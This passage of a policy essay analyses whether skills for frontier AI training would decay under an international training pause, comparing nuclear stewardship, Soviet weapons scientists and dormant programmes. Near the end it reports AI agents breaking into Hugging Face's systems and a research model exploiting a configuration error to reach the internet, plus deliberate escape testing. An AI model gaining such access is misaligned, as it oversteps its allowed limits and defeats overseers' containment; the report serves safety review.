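Congress stopped paying for the warhead before anyone built it. Later projects have been more modest. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, cites the W76-2 and the B61-13 as weapons that the laboratories produced quickly and cheaply, but both are variants of existing models. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2021) describes early studies for a more ambitious warhead, the W93, which might enter service in the 2030s. The government plans to base it on nuclear components that have already been tested, so this project too would avoid the hardest part of the work designers did when they could test.

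After more than thirty years without testing, American designers can still judge, with good evidence, whether a known weapon will work. They have had almost no practice at inventing a weapon unlike those their predecessors exploded, and none at proving that such a weapon works. The fifth premise fails for the skill of judging known designs, at least where a government spends billions of dollars a year to maintain it, and largely holds for the skill of creating and proving new ones. A state that broke out of a training pause to build a model far larger than any before it would be relying on the second skill.

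## Whether permitted AI work would keep the skills current

When nuclear testing ended, weapons designers lost the central part of their work but kept the related tasks. A training pause would be less clear-cut, because AI developers would still train smaller models. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI also encourages narrow models for uses such as medicine and climate science. For AI, the fifth premise therefore depends on how closely training these models resembles a frontier training run.

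### What each kind of work exercises

The table matches the work that the MIRI draft would allow with the skills of a frontier run.

| Permitted work | Skills it exercises | Skills it leaves idle |
|---|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Preparing data, choosing settings, finding bugs, fitting scaling laws | Nearly everything that needs more than a few dozen chips |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, under inspection | A whole pre-training run on about a thousand chips, with restarts and loss spikes | Handling failures every few minutes, linking several buildings, changing the plan in mid-run |
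| Further training of older models, up to 10^23 FLOP | Reinforcement learning, writing tasks and graders, splitting a very large model among chips | Reinforcement learning that runs for weeks on tens of thousands of chips |
| Running existing models for the public | Keeping huge clusters working, finding faulty chips, writing fast low-level code | Keeping all the chips in step, restarting a run, reading an error curve |
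| Narrow scientific models | Much of pre-training, including scaling laws | Mixing data for a general-purpose model, most reinforcement learning |
| Safety research | Testing models, examining their internals, retraining them a little | Almost everything to do with scale |
| Building and operating data centres | Power, cooling, cabling, testing new chips | Training software and the choice of settings |
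| Supercomputing outside AI | Single jobs on tens of thousands of closely linked chips, checkpoints, silent errors | Anything to do with how a model learns |

Inspected training would be the closest permitted practice for frontier training, but the rules would limit how engineers could respond to problems. The draft would require a developer to show the coalition all its code and data before a run of more than 10^22 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and engineers could use only methods on an official whitelist. The coalition would also agree in advance to a set of small changes that engineers could make during the run. When Marin's 32-billion-weight run went wrong, its engineers replaced the optimiser and then altered the model's design. Under these rules, they would probably have had to stop and ask for approval. Engineers would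 still learn to notice problems, but they would get less practice at improvising fixes.

The rules are stricter for models that predate the agreement. Any further training of these models counts as post-training, which the draft caps at 10^23 FLOP, or about three days on a thousand H100s. Reinforcement learning on the strongest models would therefore be limited to short runs. Less has been published about reinforcement learning than about any other part of training, so a team that had lost the skill would have less material to relearn it from.

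Running models for the public involves far more chips, but they are split among many separate copies of a model. If a chip fails, the software sends the requests to another copy, and the other copies keep running. The draft would widen this difference by letting inspectors insist on slow links between chips. Training needs much faster links than running a model does, so slow ones would make secret training impractical. Network engineers would then lose most of their relevant practice, and a state that left the agreement would have to rewire its clusters before it could train anything large.

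Scientific supercomputing is probably the closest work to the mechanical side of a frontier training run. Livermore's El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons for the stewardship programme, has about 44,000 accelerator chips, and a single simulation can use most of them at once. Its operators have to save and restart enormous jobs and find machines that produce wrong results. The Apertus team trained its model on a scientific supercomputer, so the two kinds of work already overlap. The draft would put every supercomputer under monitoring and could limit the precision of its arithmetic to tell simulations from AI training, but neither measure would stop operators from practising these skills. It is unclear how fast they could learn the rest of the job.

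Narrow models keep a different set of people in practice. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a model trained on a billion particle jets, the sprays of debris from high-energy collisions. Physicists fitted a scaling law to runs of at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP, then used it to predict the error of five later models. The worst prediction was off by 0.66 per cent. Anyone could fit such a law during a pause without seeking approval, since the runs used for the fit were thousands of times smaller than the draft's approval threshold.

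The draft also lets the coalition's technical body authorise runs above the cap for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. This exception could matter more than any row of the table, because a large run for a driving model would exercise many of the same skills as a large run for a language model. If the coalition granted such exceptions often, much less of the know-how would go unused than under the cap alone.

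### The size of the gap

In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the draft's cap. The real gap is probably wider by now, because Epoch can list only the runs it has enough information about, and Epoch finds that frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One more year of growth at that rate would make the gap 2,500-fold.

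The experience at risk is also recent. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's trend line implies about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Several teams would therefore have worked at this scale, a hundred times the cap, before a pause began, but most would have done so only once or twice.

Engineers would see far fewer hardware failures in a run at the cap than in one 500 times larger, the size of Grok 4's. Under the earlier assumptions of 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip and one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, a run at the cap would take about 700,000 chip-hours and have 14 failures, while the larger run would take 350 million chip-hours and have about 7,000. At the rate Meta reported for silent data corruption, the larger run would have about a hundred cases, while four out of five runs at the cap would have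 none.

But the cap limits total computation, not the number of chips, so a company could legally use 100,000 H100s for seven hours. It could start training a huge model, stop at 10^24 FLOP and throw the result away. At Meta's rate of one failure every 18 minutes, the company's engineers would deal with about 23 failures, after first getting the whole network running. Inspectors would have good reason to suspect such a run, and either the American or the Chinese side could refuse it. The slow links between chips might rule it out anyway. Still, negotiators who want these skills to fade would have to limit the number of chips in a run as well as its FLOP.

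### What small runs can predict

A gap in size would matter less if engineers could learn what they need to know about large runs from small ones. Developers predict a larger model's error with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to small runs, and choose its training settings with hyperparameter transfer.

The most widely used scaling law, often called the Chinchilla law after a DeepMind model, is

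$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $L$ is the model's error, $N$ is its number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. $E$ is the floor, the error that would remain however large the run. Engineers estimate the other constants from small runs. Because the FLOP needed are roughly $6ND$, they can then work out which mix of model size and data gives the lowest error for a given budget.

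Recent tests show that scaling laws fitted to cheaper training runs predict more expensive ones well when the gap in scale is fairly small. *Skaling* (2026) fits several laws to the cheaper runs in a public collection and uses them to predict the 112 most expensive ones. A new formula was off by 0.6 per cent on average, and the Chinchilla law by almost four times as much. The Chinchilla law's error was largest, at about 3.5 per cent, near the best balance of model size and data, where a developer would usually want to be.

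*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reanalysed 245 runs from the original Chinchilla study. The best formula fitted to models with up to 4 billion weights predicted the larger models' error to within about 0.8 per cent. For a different family of models, a formula without the floor gave predictions on a word-guessing test that were wrong by 22 per cent. Adding the floor cut this to 6 per cent, or 10 per cent for a version of the family trained on data without duplicates.

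Very small models can also be informative. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that scaling laws hold even for models with a few million weights, provided that each one is tuned carefully. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models of 14 and 30 million weights and used it to predict results for models 2 to 20 times larger. The paper describes the transfer as clean, but the typical error was about 8 per cent, compared with 5 per cent on the runs used for the fit. The test was hard, because some runs repeated the same data dozens of times. Even so, an 8 per cent error could easily hide the difference between a good design and a mediocre one.

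Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training starts. The most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. If it is too low, training wastes time, and if it is too high the run becomes unstable. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes two ways to find it for a model too big to experiment on. Engineers can measure the best rate at several small sizes and extend the curve. Or they can build the model so that the best rate hardly changes with size, the idea behind a method called µP. For most of the weights, µP with a standard optimiser gives

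$$\eta_{\text{large}} = \eta_{\text{small}} \times \frac{w_{\text{small}}}{w_{\text{large}}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w$ is the width of the model's layers. A model sixteen times wider gets a sixteenth of the rate.

A team that did this every week on permitted models would stay good at it. Some other settings also carry over to larger models. *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that the best split of a training run between its main phase and its final phase, when engineers lower the learning rate, stayed about the same as models grew.

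### Where the predictions fail

A well-known mistake shows the danger of relying on small experiments. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that the best model size grows with computation to the power 0.73. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent near 0.5. With 500 times as much computation, a team would make its model 93 times larger by the first rule and 22 times larger by the second. Researchers later attributed the discrepancy to small-scale experiments, as *Small-Scale Experiments* recounts. Before Hoffmann's paper, developers had spent large sums on models too big for their data.

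Forecast errors also grow with distance from the trial runs. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), uncertainty about the exponent makes the forecast less certain in proportion to the logarithm of that distance, and uncertainty about the floor adds to this. Neither the tests above nor Marin's reached even the draft's cap.

A state that broke out of the pause would have one advantage over the pioneers, because its companies would have results from the old large runs on file. Those results show where the scaling curve lies for large runs, so a team repeating an old recipe would hardly need to extrapolate. But changing the data or the optimiser can change the curve, so that the old results no longer lie on it. The more a team had improved its methods during the pause, the less it could learn from its old large runs about the next one.

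Settings scaled up from a small model are no safer. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out that they do not by themselves guarantee that the large model will even outperform the small one. A large 2025 test by Lucas Lingle, summarised in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), confirmed that µP, a method for transferring settings between model sizes, works but found it sensitive to details of the model's design. In the experiments for *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), learning rates from a model of about 50 million weights were slightly wrong for larger models and did not carry over to runs with more steps. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) adds that nobody has adequately tested how far the fitted curves can be extrapolated.

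A slightly wrong learning rate may only waste some chip time, but it can also ruin a training run, as the spikes in Marin's small trial suggest. An engineer who had worked below the cap for eight years would know the formulas well but might have little sense of when to distrust them.

Small runs can also mislead a team about which methods are valuable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the progress in algorithms depends on scale. Frontier developers became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while developers of small models gained far less. An idea that matters greatly at 10^26 FLOP may look minor at 10^22, and researchers under a cap would have no reason to pursue it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long limit on computation might instead lead them to methods that get more and more out of small runs. Those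 methods would make the permitted models more capable, but some might be a poor guide to building a very large model.

So the fifth premise is false for most of the daily work of training but true for testing one's judgment against a very large run. How much that matters depends on how the agreement handles the knowledge itself, and the two main plans handle it in opposite ways.

### The MIRI draft: restricting research

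Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train. A division of the coalition's technical body would sort this research into controlled work, which governments would monitor, and prohibited work, which nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish.

The draft's ban applies to research on better methods, so a professor could presumably go on teaching the methods on the whitelist. Someone would have to, or nobody could do the training that the draft allows. This teaching could preserve some tacit knowledge, which MacKenzie and Spinardi thought is lost when nobody trains apprentices. The skill that would fade fastest is the ability to invent a method, test it and make it work at a larger scale.

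The draft leaves officials to decide whether an improvement like Meta's restart method for 100,000 chips is prohibited, so it is hard to say where the line would fall. Most engineers would not want to risk breaking the law, and Scher and colleagues expect social norms to have a large effect, since most researchers want to be law-abiding and employed. The loss of skills would therefore probably extend well beyond the work the article forbids.

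Article VIII would also preserve know-how, perhaps unintentionally. It restricts research on better AI chips, and the whitelist discourages new training methods. A ten-year-old configuration file might therefore still suit a restarted team's machines, and the results of the team's old large runs might still fit the scaling curve for new ones.

Scher and colleagues restrict research because, by the estimate they use, the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a legal training run would match one the size of Grok 4's in less than six years. The loss of skill would be a by-product that their plan does not rely on, but it would help the agreement by giving the other members longer to respond to a state that left.

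The drawback is that the coalition's inspectors would need the same skills. They would have to read training code, judge whether a proposed change is harmless and repeat some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it honestly. In the first few years the coalition could hire people who had worked at the AI companies, but after twenty years its inspectors would have to recognise disguised frontier training runs without ever having seen a frontier run.

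Safety researchers would also lack experience. They could study the old models indefinitely, but they could not test whether a new safety method still worked in a much larger one. Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors, for example, did not carry over cleanly to its production-scale models. One of the draft's possible conditions for lifting the restrictions is a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. Even if the safety research succeeded, the people running that project would be attempting a more dangerous training run than any before it, with little recent practice.

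### Plan A: publishing almost everything

Plan A would preserve know-how by spreading it. Anyone could see nearly everything that an AI company's researchers see, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. That includes training code, model designs and scaling curves. Anyone could also run the same experiments. The weights would stay secret, even from the researchers.

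This would supply much of what today's public record leaves out, such as failed experiments and the reasons for a choice. Outsiders could even watch the error curve of a large training run in real time and argue about what a fluctuation meant. That is much closer to an apprenticeship than reading a report two years later, although the outsiders would not be responsible for the run.

Large training runs would also continue. According to Axios, the plan calls for companies in several countries to go on "scaling slowly and safely". Skills would therefore hardly decay, so the plan relies on hardware to slow a breakout. The United States and China would each build new data centres near the other's territory, so that they could be destroyed if the deal collapsed.

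The best argument for openness is that it produces people competent to check compliance. The METR researcher had recently led a risk assessment of several AI companies. METR had to decide its questions in advance, lawyers vetted the answers it received, and for months it could not discuss them with outside experts. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner about unlocked doors. With open research, scientists at rival companies could see whether a company was following the rules, and they would be the best qualified to understand what they saw.

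But a secret project, or a country outside the agreement, could learn from the same publications how to train a frontier model. The plan is meant to limit this harm by having most progress come from more chips, which inspectors can count, rather than from better algorithms, which anyone can copy. It would also require AI companies to reveal extremely valuable secrets and the United States to give up much of its lead. The METR researcher thinks a more limited system of outside auditors is more likely. Auditors would stay competent under that system, but far fewer people would learn what the auditors learned.

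### A small team that stays in practice

A third design, modelled on stockpile stewardship, would let most of the profession lose its skills in large-scale training while a small supervised team maintained them. Neither plan includes such a team, but the MIRI draft's exception for authorised runs could provide the legal basis for one.

Suppose the coalition let a joint American and Chinese team use 100,000 H100s for one week a year. At Meta's failure rate, the team would deal with about 560 interruptions, enough to keep the recovery software working and its operators in practice. But the chips would also perform 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is 24 times the cap and slightly more than outside estimates for GPT-4. If the team trained on good data with current methods, each exercise could produce a powerful new model.

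The coalition could avoid this by training on meaningless text, which would put almost the same strain on the machines and teach the model nothing useful. But that would not give anyone practice in judging how a model is learning. To practice that, the team could restart old runs from copies saved just before something went wrong and ask newcomers what they would do. Their teachers would know how each case ended, much as the instructors at Los Alamos know the results of old tests. The coalition would destroy the weights after each exercise.

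These exercises would train inspectors who knew from experience what a large run looks like. If the coalition allowed it, safety researchers could occasionally use them to test a method at scale. The exercises would also leave somebody able to run the first legal frontier project when the pause ended. As with stewardship, the team would probably be much better at repeating known designs than at creating new ones, but that might be enough for inspection.

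The danger is that both governments would know exactly whom to recruit if they decided to leave. A few dozen people with current skills could train many others, and under the MIRI draft the chips would already be available. The coalition could try to divide the work so that neither country's half of the team could complete a training run alone, but people who work side by side tend to learn each other's jobs.

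This design has an advantage over a strict ban. Under a strict ban, a government that secretly kept its engineers in practice would gain a lead over those that obeyed, and each government would have reason to fear that the other was doing so. A shared team would shorten breakout time for both sides by about the same amount, and each would know roughly how good the other's people were.

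## Where idled engineers would go

The sixth premise of the decay argument is that a pause would scatter the people who know how to train frontier models. A state that wanted them back would have to find them, persuade them to return and rebuild the team.

### How many people have the skill

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They first counted the contributors named in companies' own reports, which came to 2,708. OpenAI listed 470 for GPT-5, Google 1,135 for Gemini 1.5 and Meta 559 for Llama 3, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot listed a total of 544 for one model each. Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough detail to count, so they rounded up generously to allow for those two and a few others. The lists are only a rough guide because they include people who gathered data or wrote tests but never made a decision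 about a large training run.

David Luan, who then headed Amazon's AGI research lab, gave a much smaller number in a 2025 interview that Scher and colleagues cite. He said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the huge computing budget a frontier model requires. This was his impression, and trust depends on reputation, so the number probably leaves out capable people who never had the chance to lead a big run. Still, companies have been paying as if he were roughly right. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* likens the pay of star researchers to that of professional athletes.

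Luan's number matters more for estimating how much know-how would decay. Most of the 5,000 have skills they would keep using in permitted work, whereas the judgment at risk belongs mainly to people who have made the decisions in a very large run. If a tenth of each group left the field each year, 43 per cent would remain after eight years, whether the group began with 5,000 people or 150. But a small group is much more likely to lose some skills altogether. If thirty people understand a particular kind of fault at the start, at least one will almost certainly remain after eight years, but if only three do, there is nearly a one in five chance that all of them will have left.

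A small group is also cheap to keep. Paying 150 people a million dollars a year each would cost about as much per year as 4,800 H100s did in 2025. A government that wanted to be able to restart training could easily afford that.

### Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

The best precedent for people with dangerous skills suddenly losing their work is the collapse of the Soviet Union. In 1992, American intelligence agencies estimated that some 900,000 people had worked in the Soviet nuclear weapons complex, but only about 2,000 of them knew in detail how to design a weapon. Western governments feared that some of those people would sell what they knew.

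Russian scientists' incomes had collapsed. State funding for science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, according to Ball and Gerber in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. Official Russian statistics show that employment in research and development fell by more than half during the 1990s. Most people who left science stayed in Russia. In *Swords into Market Shares*, Schweitzer (2000) wrote that few weapons scientists had sold secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen in Russian cities.

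Some did emigrate. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* cites a Pentagon adviser's figure of about 300 people from Biopreparat, a Soviet bioweapons organisation, who had gone to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that worried Western governments. Igor Domaradskij, a former institute director, wrote in his memoir that he was so desperate for work in 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. The next year he offered them to the president of a Russian republic and reportedly heard nothing back.

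The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which opened in 1994, to keep weapons scientists at home. The center paid them to do civilian research, usually at the institutes where they already worked, and by its own count it eventually supported about 70,000 people.

Ball, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Gerber, a sociologist, tried to find out whether this sort of help worked by surveying 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants. About 21 per cent of the scientists said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12 per cent among those with Western grants and 25 per cent among the rest. Scientists who had worked on weapons were as willing as the others. According to the abstract of *Will Russian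 Scientists Go Rogue?*, grants from Russian sources made no difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that grant holders were less tempted simply because they were more successful.

These results warrant caution. The grants were not awarded at random, and the State Department programme that supported the centre also paid for the survey. The ministry in charge of nuclear weapons refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the people of most concern are missing from the sample. And respondents who said they would consider a job in Syria were not committing themselves to taking one.

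In a survey for the Carnegie Endowment, published in 2001, about one in seven respondents in the closed nuclear cities said they would like to work abroad. RFE/RL found the report disturbing because it came after almost a decade of efforts to prevent leaks. But people who want to work abroad would not necessarily agree to build a bomb there.

Knowledge could also leave the former Soviet Union without scientists emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a "brain drain through training", in which foreign specialists came there to learn. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. An assessment of the centre from National Academies Press pointed out that scientists could pass on information while travelling or over the internet, and that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do damage.

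The later criticism of these programmes is the most relevant to a training pause. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal programmes, examined a similar scheme at the Department of Energy. More than half of the scientists paid through the projects it reviewed had never claimed any weapons experience, and institutes were using the money to recruit and keep young staff. Lincoln Daily News (2011) quotes a critic of the Moscow centre who thought that whatever good it did by diverting people from weapons "it probably undid by supporting these institutes, which are weapons institutes". The same article credits the centre with creating a civilian research community almost from scratch.

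Both descriptions are probably accurate. Paying experts to stay where they are stops them from taking their knowledge abroad, but it also keeps the old team together. A coalition that paid idle AI engineers for the same reason would shorten the breakout time of the state that employed them.

### Experts without their teams

Even if more Russian weapons scientists had gone abroad, they might have been less useful than people feared. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that such expertise belongs largely to groups. Secrecy divided the Soviet programme so strictly that a specialist might know one part of the work well but never have met the people who did the rest. A recruit who moved alone left behind the technicians, the managers and the colleagues who would have noticed a mistake.

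Ouagrham-Gormley found that even transfers between institutes inside the Soviet Union were slow, despite full documentation, and that they went better when experienced people moved with the work. A new organisation could also waste its experts if it kept staff apart or its leaders demanded quick results. The programmes she compares also differed in funding and political support, so nobody can say exactly how much of a failure came from breaking up teams.

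After the Second World War, by contrast, the United States hired Wernher von Braun and more than a hundred of his fellow German rocket engineers under Project Overcast, and shipped over parts for their V-2 rockets. Scher and colleagues cite the project as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well. Many of the engineers stayed together for the next twenty years and led the development of the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon.

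An AI engineer who moved alone would probably lose less than a weapons specialist would. Much of what the engineer's former colleagues contributed would exist as code, and an AI model could do some of their work. But someone who had spent five years on one company's cluster network might know very little about the company's data or reinforcement learning.

### The cancelled collider

The Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, is a civilian case without the secrecy. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after the country had spent about $2 billion on it. Around 2,000 people lost their jobs. Some went to other accelerators or to universities, and others used their mathematics and programming skills in finance and computing.

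*Tunnel Visions*, a 2015 history of the Superconducting Super Collider by Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb, attributes part of the project's trouble to how its team was assembled. The project built a new laboratory on empty land instead of expanding an existing one, and it mixed physicists with defence industry engineers who were used to working quite differently. Many were very good at their jobs, but they struggled to work as one organisation. A state that recalled its engineers from forty employers might have similar trouble getting them to work together.

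Particle physicists kept their skills because Europe was planning a collider too. Many American physicists who had been preparing experiments for the cancelled collider in Texas joined the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which started up in 2008. The United States has not built a rival to it. The cancellation therefore weakened American ability to build such machines, but didn't do much harm to the world's ability to build them.

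When the Superconducting Super Collider was cancelled, physicists could still go to CERN in Geneva. Engineers idled by a global training pause would have no equivalent, because no member country could lawfully host large training runs. This is the main reason to think that dispersal would do more damage in AI than it did in physics. In another respect, the comparison is too pessimistic. The collider's staff never operated the machine, whereas the people leaving AI companies would have already completed frontier runs and would leave working software behind.

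### Likely employers, and how fast a team could return

Under the MIRI draft, most engineers would probably stay near the industry at first. AI companies could keep selling access to their existing models, which would keep their cluster engineers busy. Specialists in designing training runs would be harder to place, especially once their employers believed the halt would last. Some would join chip makers, cloud providers or companies that build self-driving cars and medical models. The coalition would want others as inspectors. Trading firms would also want to hire them, and people have already moved from trading to AI, as when DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund.

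These people would be in a different position from the Soviet scientists, whose wages had become nearly worthless in towns with no other employer. Many AI engineers own shares in their companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A pause would presumably lower the value of such shares, but many engineers would still be wealthy enough not to need to sell their knowledge. They might also have too little need of the money to return to AI work after the pause.

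A state that wanted to reassemble the idled engineers should be able to find them within days, since most would have public careers and former colleagues who knew where they were. Hiring them might take weeks or a few months, depending on pay and on whether the government could order them back. AI staff already change employers in groups. CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* reports that Amazon hired Luan and his team from the start-up Adept, and that he was leaving less than two years later. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened within days to follow him to Microsoft. But they were still a working team, with a leader they wanted to follow. After eight years in different jobs, many of the idled engineers would have families settled elsewhere and no wish to work 80-hour weeks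 again.

Some engineers would also refuse to return on principle. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during World War II, at first declined to go back to work on the hydrogen bomb, and changed his mind only after the Korean War began. Engineers who had lived for years under a treaty meant to prevent human extinction might object much more strongly than he did, particularly if their own government was breaking it.

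Dispersal therefore weakens the old team but carries knowledge to places that never had it. Suppose that ten companies each have fifteen of Luan's 150 people, and that after some years they are spread across sixty employers in twenty countries. None of the ten companies could start a frontier run as quickly as before. But ten or fifteen countries that had nobody with this experience would now have someone who could advise a government, teach or assemble a new team.

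Whether dispersal does more good or harm depends on who is likely to break out. It helps if the danger is that the United States or China leaves the agreement, because each has the chips but would lack the people. If the danger is a secret project in a country that never had a frontier company, dispersal hurts, although that country would still need to get the chips. Chips are easier to track than knowledge, so the benefit would probably outweigh the harm while chip controls hold. Improvements in algorithms would change this, because a project that needed fewer chips would be easier to hide and would gain more from one well-informed adviser.

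### Monitoring where researchers work

Article IX of the MIRI draft provides for tracking these people, mainly to check that nobody is doing forbidden research. Every member state would have an agency that stayed in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punished violations and received reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, with someone from the researcher's own government present. The coalition could also monitor their employment and place auditors in organisations that seemed risky.

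Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the group is small. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and the main hardware companies employ around a million, so tracking everyone with relevant knowledge would be a much bigger task. For hardware, they suggest that watching the companies would be cheaper than watching individuals.

Employment records could reveal a breakout to member governments before any chips changed use. If sixty former training engineers left their jobs in one month and their new employers were all vague about the engineers' work, other members would notice. Similarly, in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that American scientists were working on a bomb because they had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. But the same records would also give a departing government an up-to-date list of engineers to call, so it could find them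 faster.

The civil-liberties objection to Article IX is that it would monitor people because of work that was legal when they did it. They would not have to be suspected of anything, and the monitoring might last for the rest of their careers. A Chinese researcher might have to answer questions from American officials, or an American from Chinese officials, while an official from their own country listened. Someone who wanted to change jobs could have to explain why. The draft also restricts what researchers may teach and publish, so they would have fewer ways to use what they know.

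Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the tracking of researchers. They reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom far more, and that narrow rules, transparency and control by several countries would limit the abuse. They also point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research.

The first part of that reply may justify some monitoring, if one shares their view of the danger, but it doesn't establish how much. Their precedent for employment monitoring is the Moscow science centre, which offered grants to people who chose to apply. Article IX would add penalties, and a footnote in the draft suggests that governments might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A scheme closer to the Moscow centre's would pay former frontier engineers a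 stipend to report their jobs once a year. This would give the coalition much of the same information with less coercion, but it would miss anyone who declined the money, and those might be the people the coalition most wanted to know about.

Heavy monitoring could also make engineers disperse faster. An engineer who expected foreign inspectors to interview her for as long as she worked near AI would have a strong reason to change fields or move to a country outside the agreement.

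### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have each interrupted some frontier training in 2026, which gives a small glimpse of what companies do with idle training staff.

OpenAI first interrupted training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and tests continued. Engineers spent the time isolating the research clusters from the internet, extending the monitoring and attacking their own defences to find weaknesses. They then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume, giving priority to safety research. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's later *Path to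 Astra*.

OpenAI paused a second time in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

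On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, had already moved to safety and security projects, and that more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, were following. UA.News adds that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for part of the lost time.

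In early December 2026, OpenAI was training frontier models again, while Anthropic was waiting until January, or later if its security work fell short. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). That rule would slow the company a little without leaving its training engineers idle.

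This is weak evidence about a pause of several years. Even at the rate of forgetting that Benkard estimated for Lockheed, a team would lose only about 6 per cent of its experience in six weeks, and these teams kept doing related work throughout. OpenAI's restart was gradual because each kind of work had to meet new security rules, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone had forgotten how to do the training.

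The pauses are more informative about whether engineers would disperse. Both companies found other useful work for their engineers in-house, and Anthropic could move more than a hundred people to safety projects knowing that it could move them back. It had good reason to keep them, because it expected to need them in January. A company facing a halt with no end date would have to decide each year whether to keep paying a team it might never need again.

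## How long dormant programmes took to restart

The AI companies' pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, but other technical programmes have restarted after gaps of up to 25 years. Their histories are the closest thing to a test of the decay argument's last premise, that relearning would take longer than the other steps of a breakout. The relevant facts in each case are how long the programme was idle, how long the restart took, what it cost, and how much of the delay came from lost skill rather than from missing buildings, suppliers, licences or money.

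### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until 1989, then closed and later dismantled the production building, keeping only a small pilot plant for test batches. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines, and needed new Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is the fullest public account of what followed.

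The National Nuclear Security Administration expected the trouble, because it had kept few records of the process and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. It planned to open a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning before full production. Meanwhile, engineers would practise in the pilot plant and work on a substitute material in case they failed.

The new plant, the first manufacturing building added at Y-12 in 30 years, was due to open in March 2005, on a schedule with no slack. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. Late in the project, the agency told the contractor to meet stricter safety rules, which meant installing earthquake-proof equipment. The plant opened about a year late. The manager of the warhead programme complained, but had no authority over the building.

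The agency also stopped paying for the pilot plant in 2003, because other warheads had priority, and restored only some of the work a year later. It had dropped the substitute material at the start, partly because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests and partly because the agency was confident it could make the original again. In its own review of an earlier refurbishment, the agency had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

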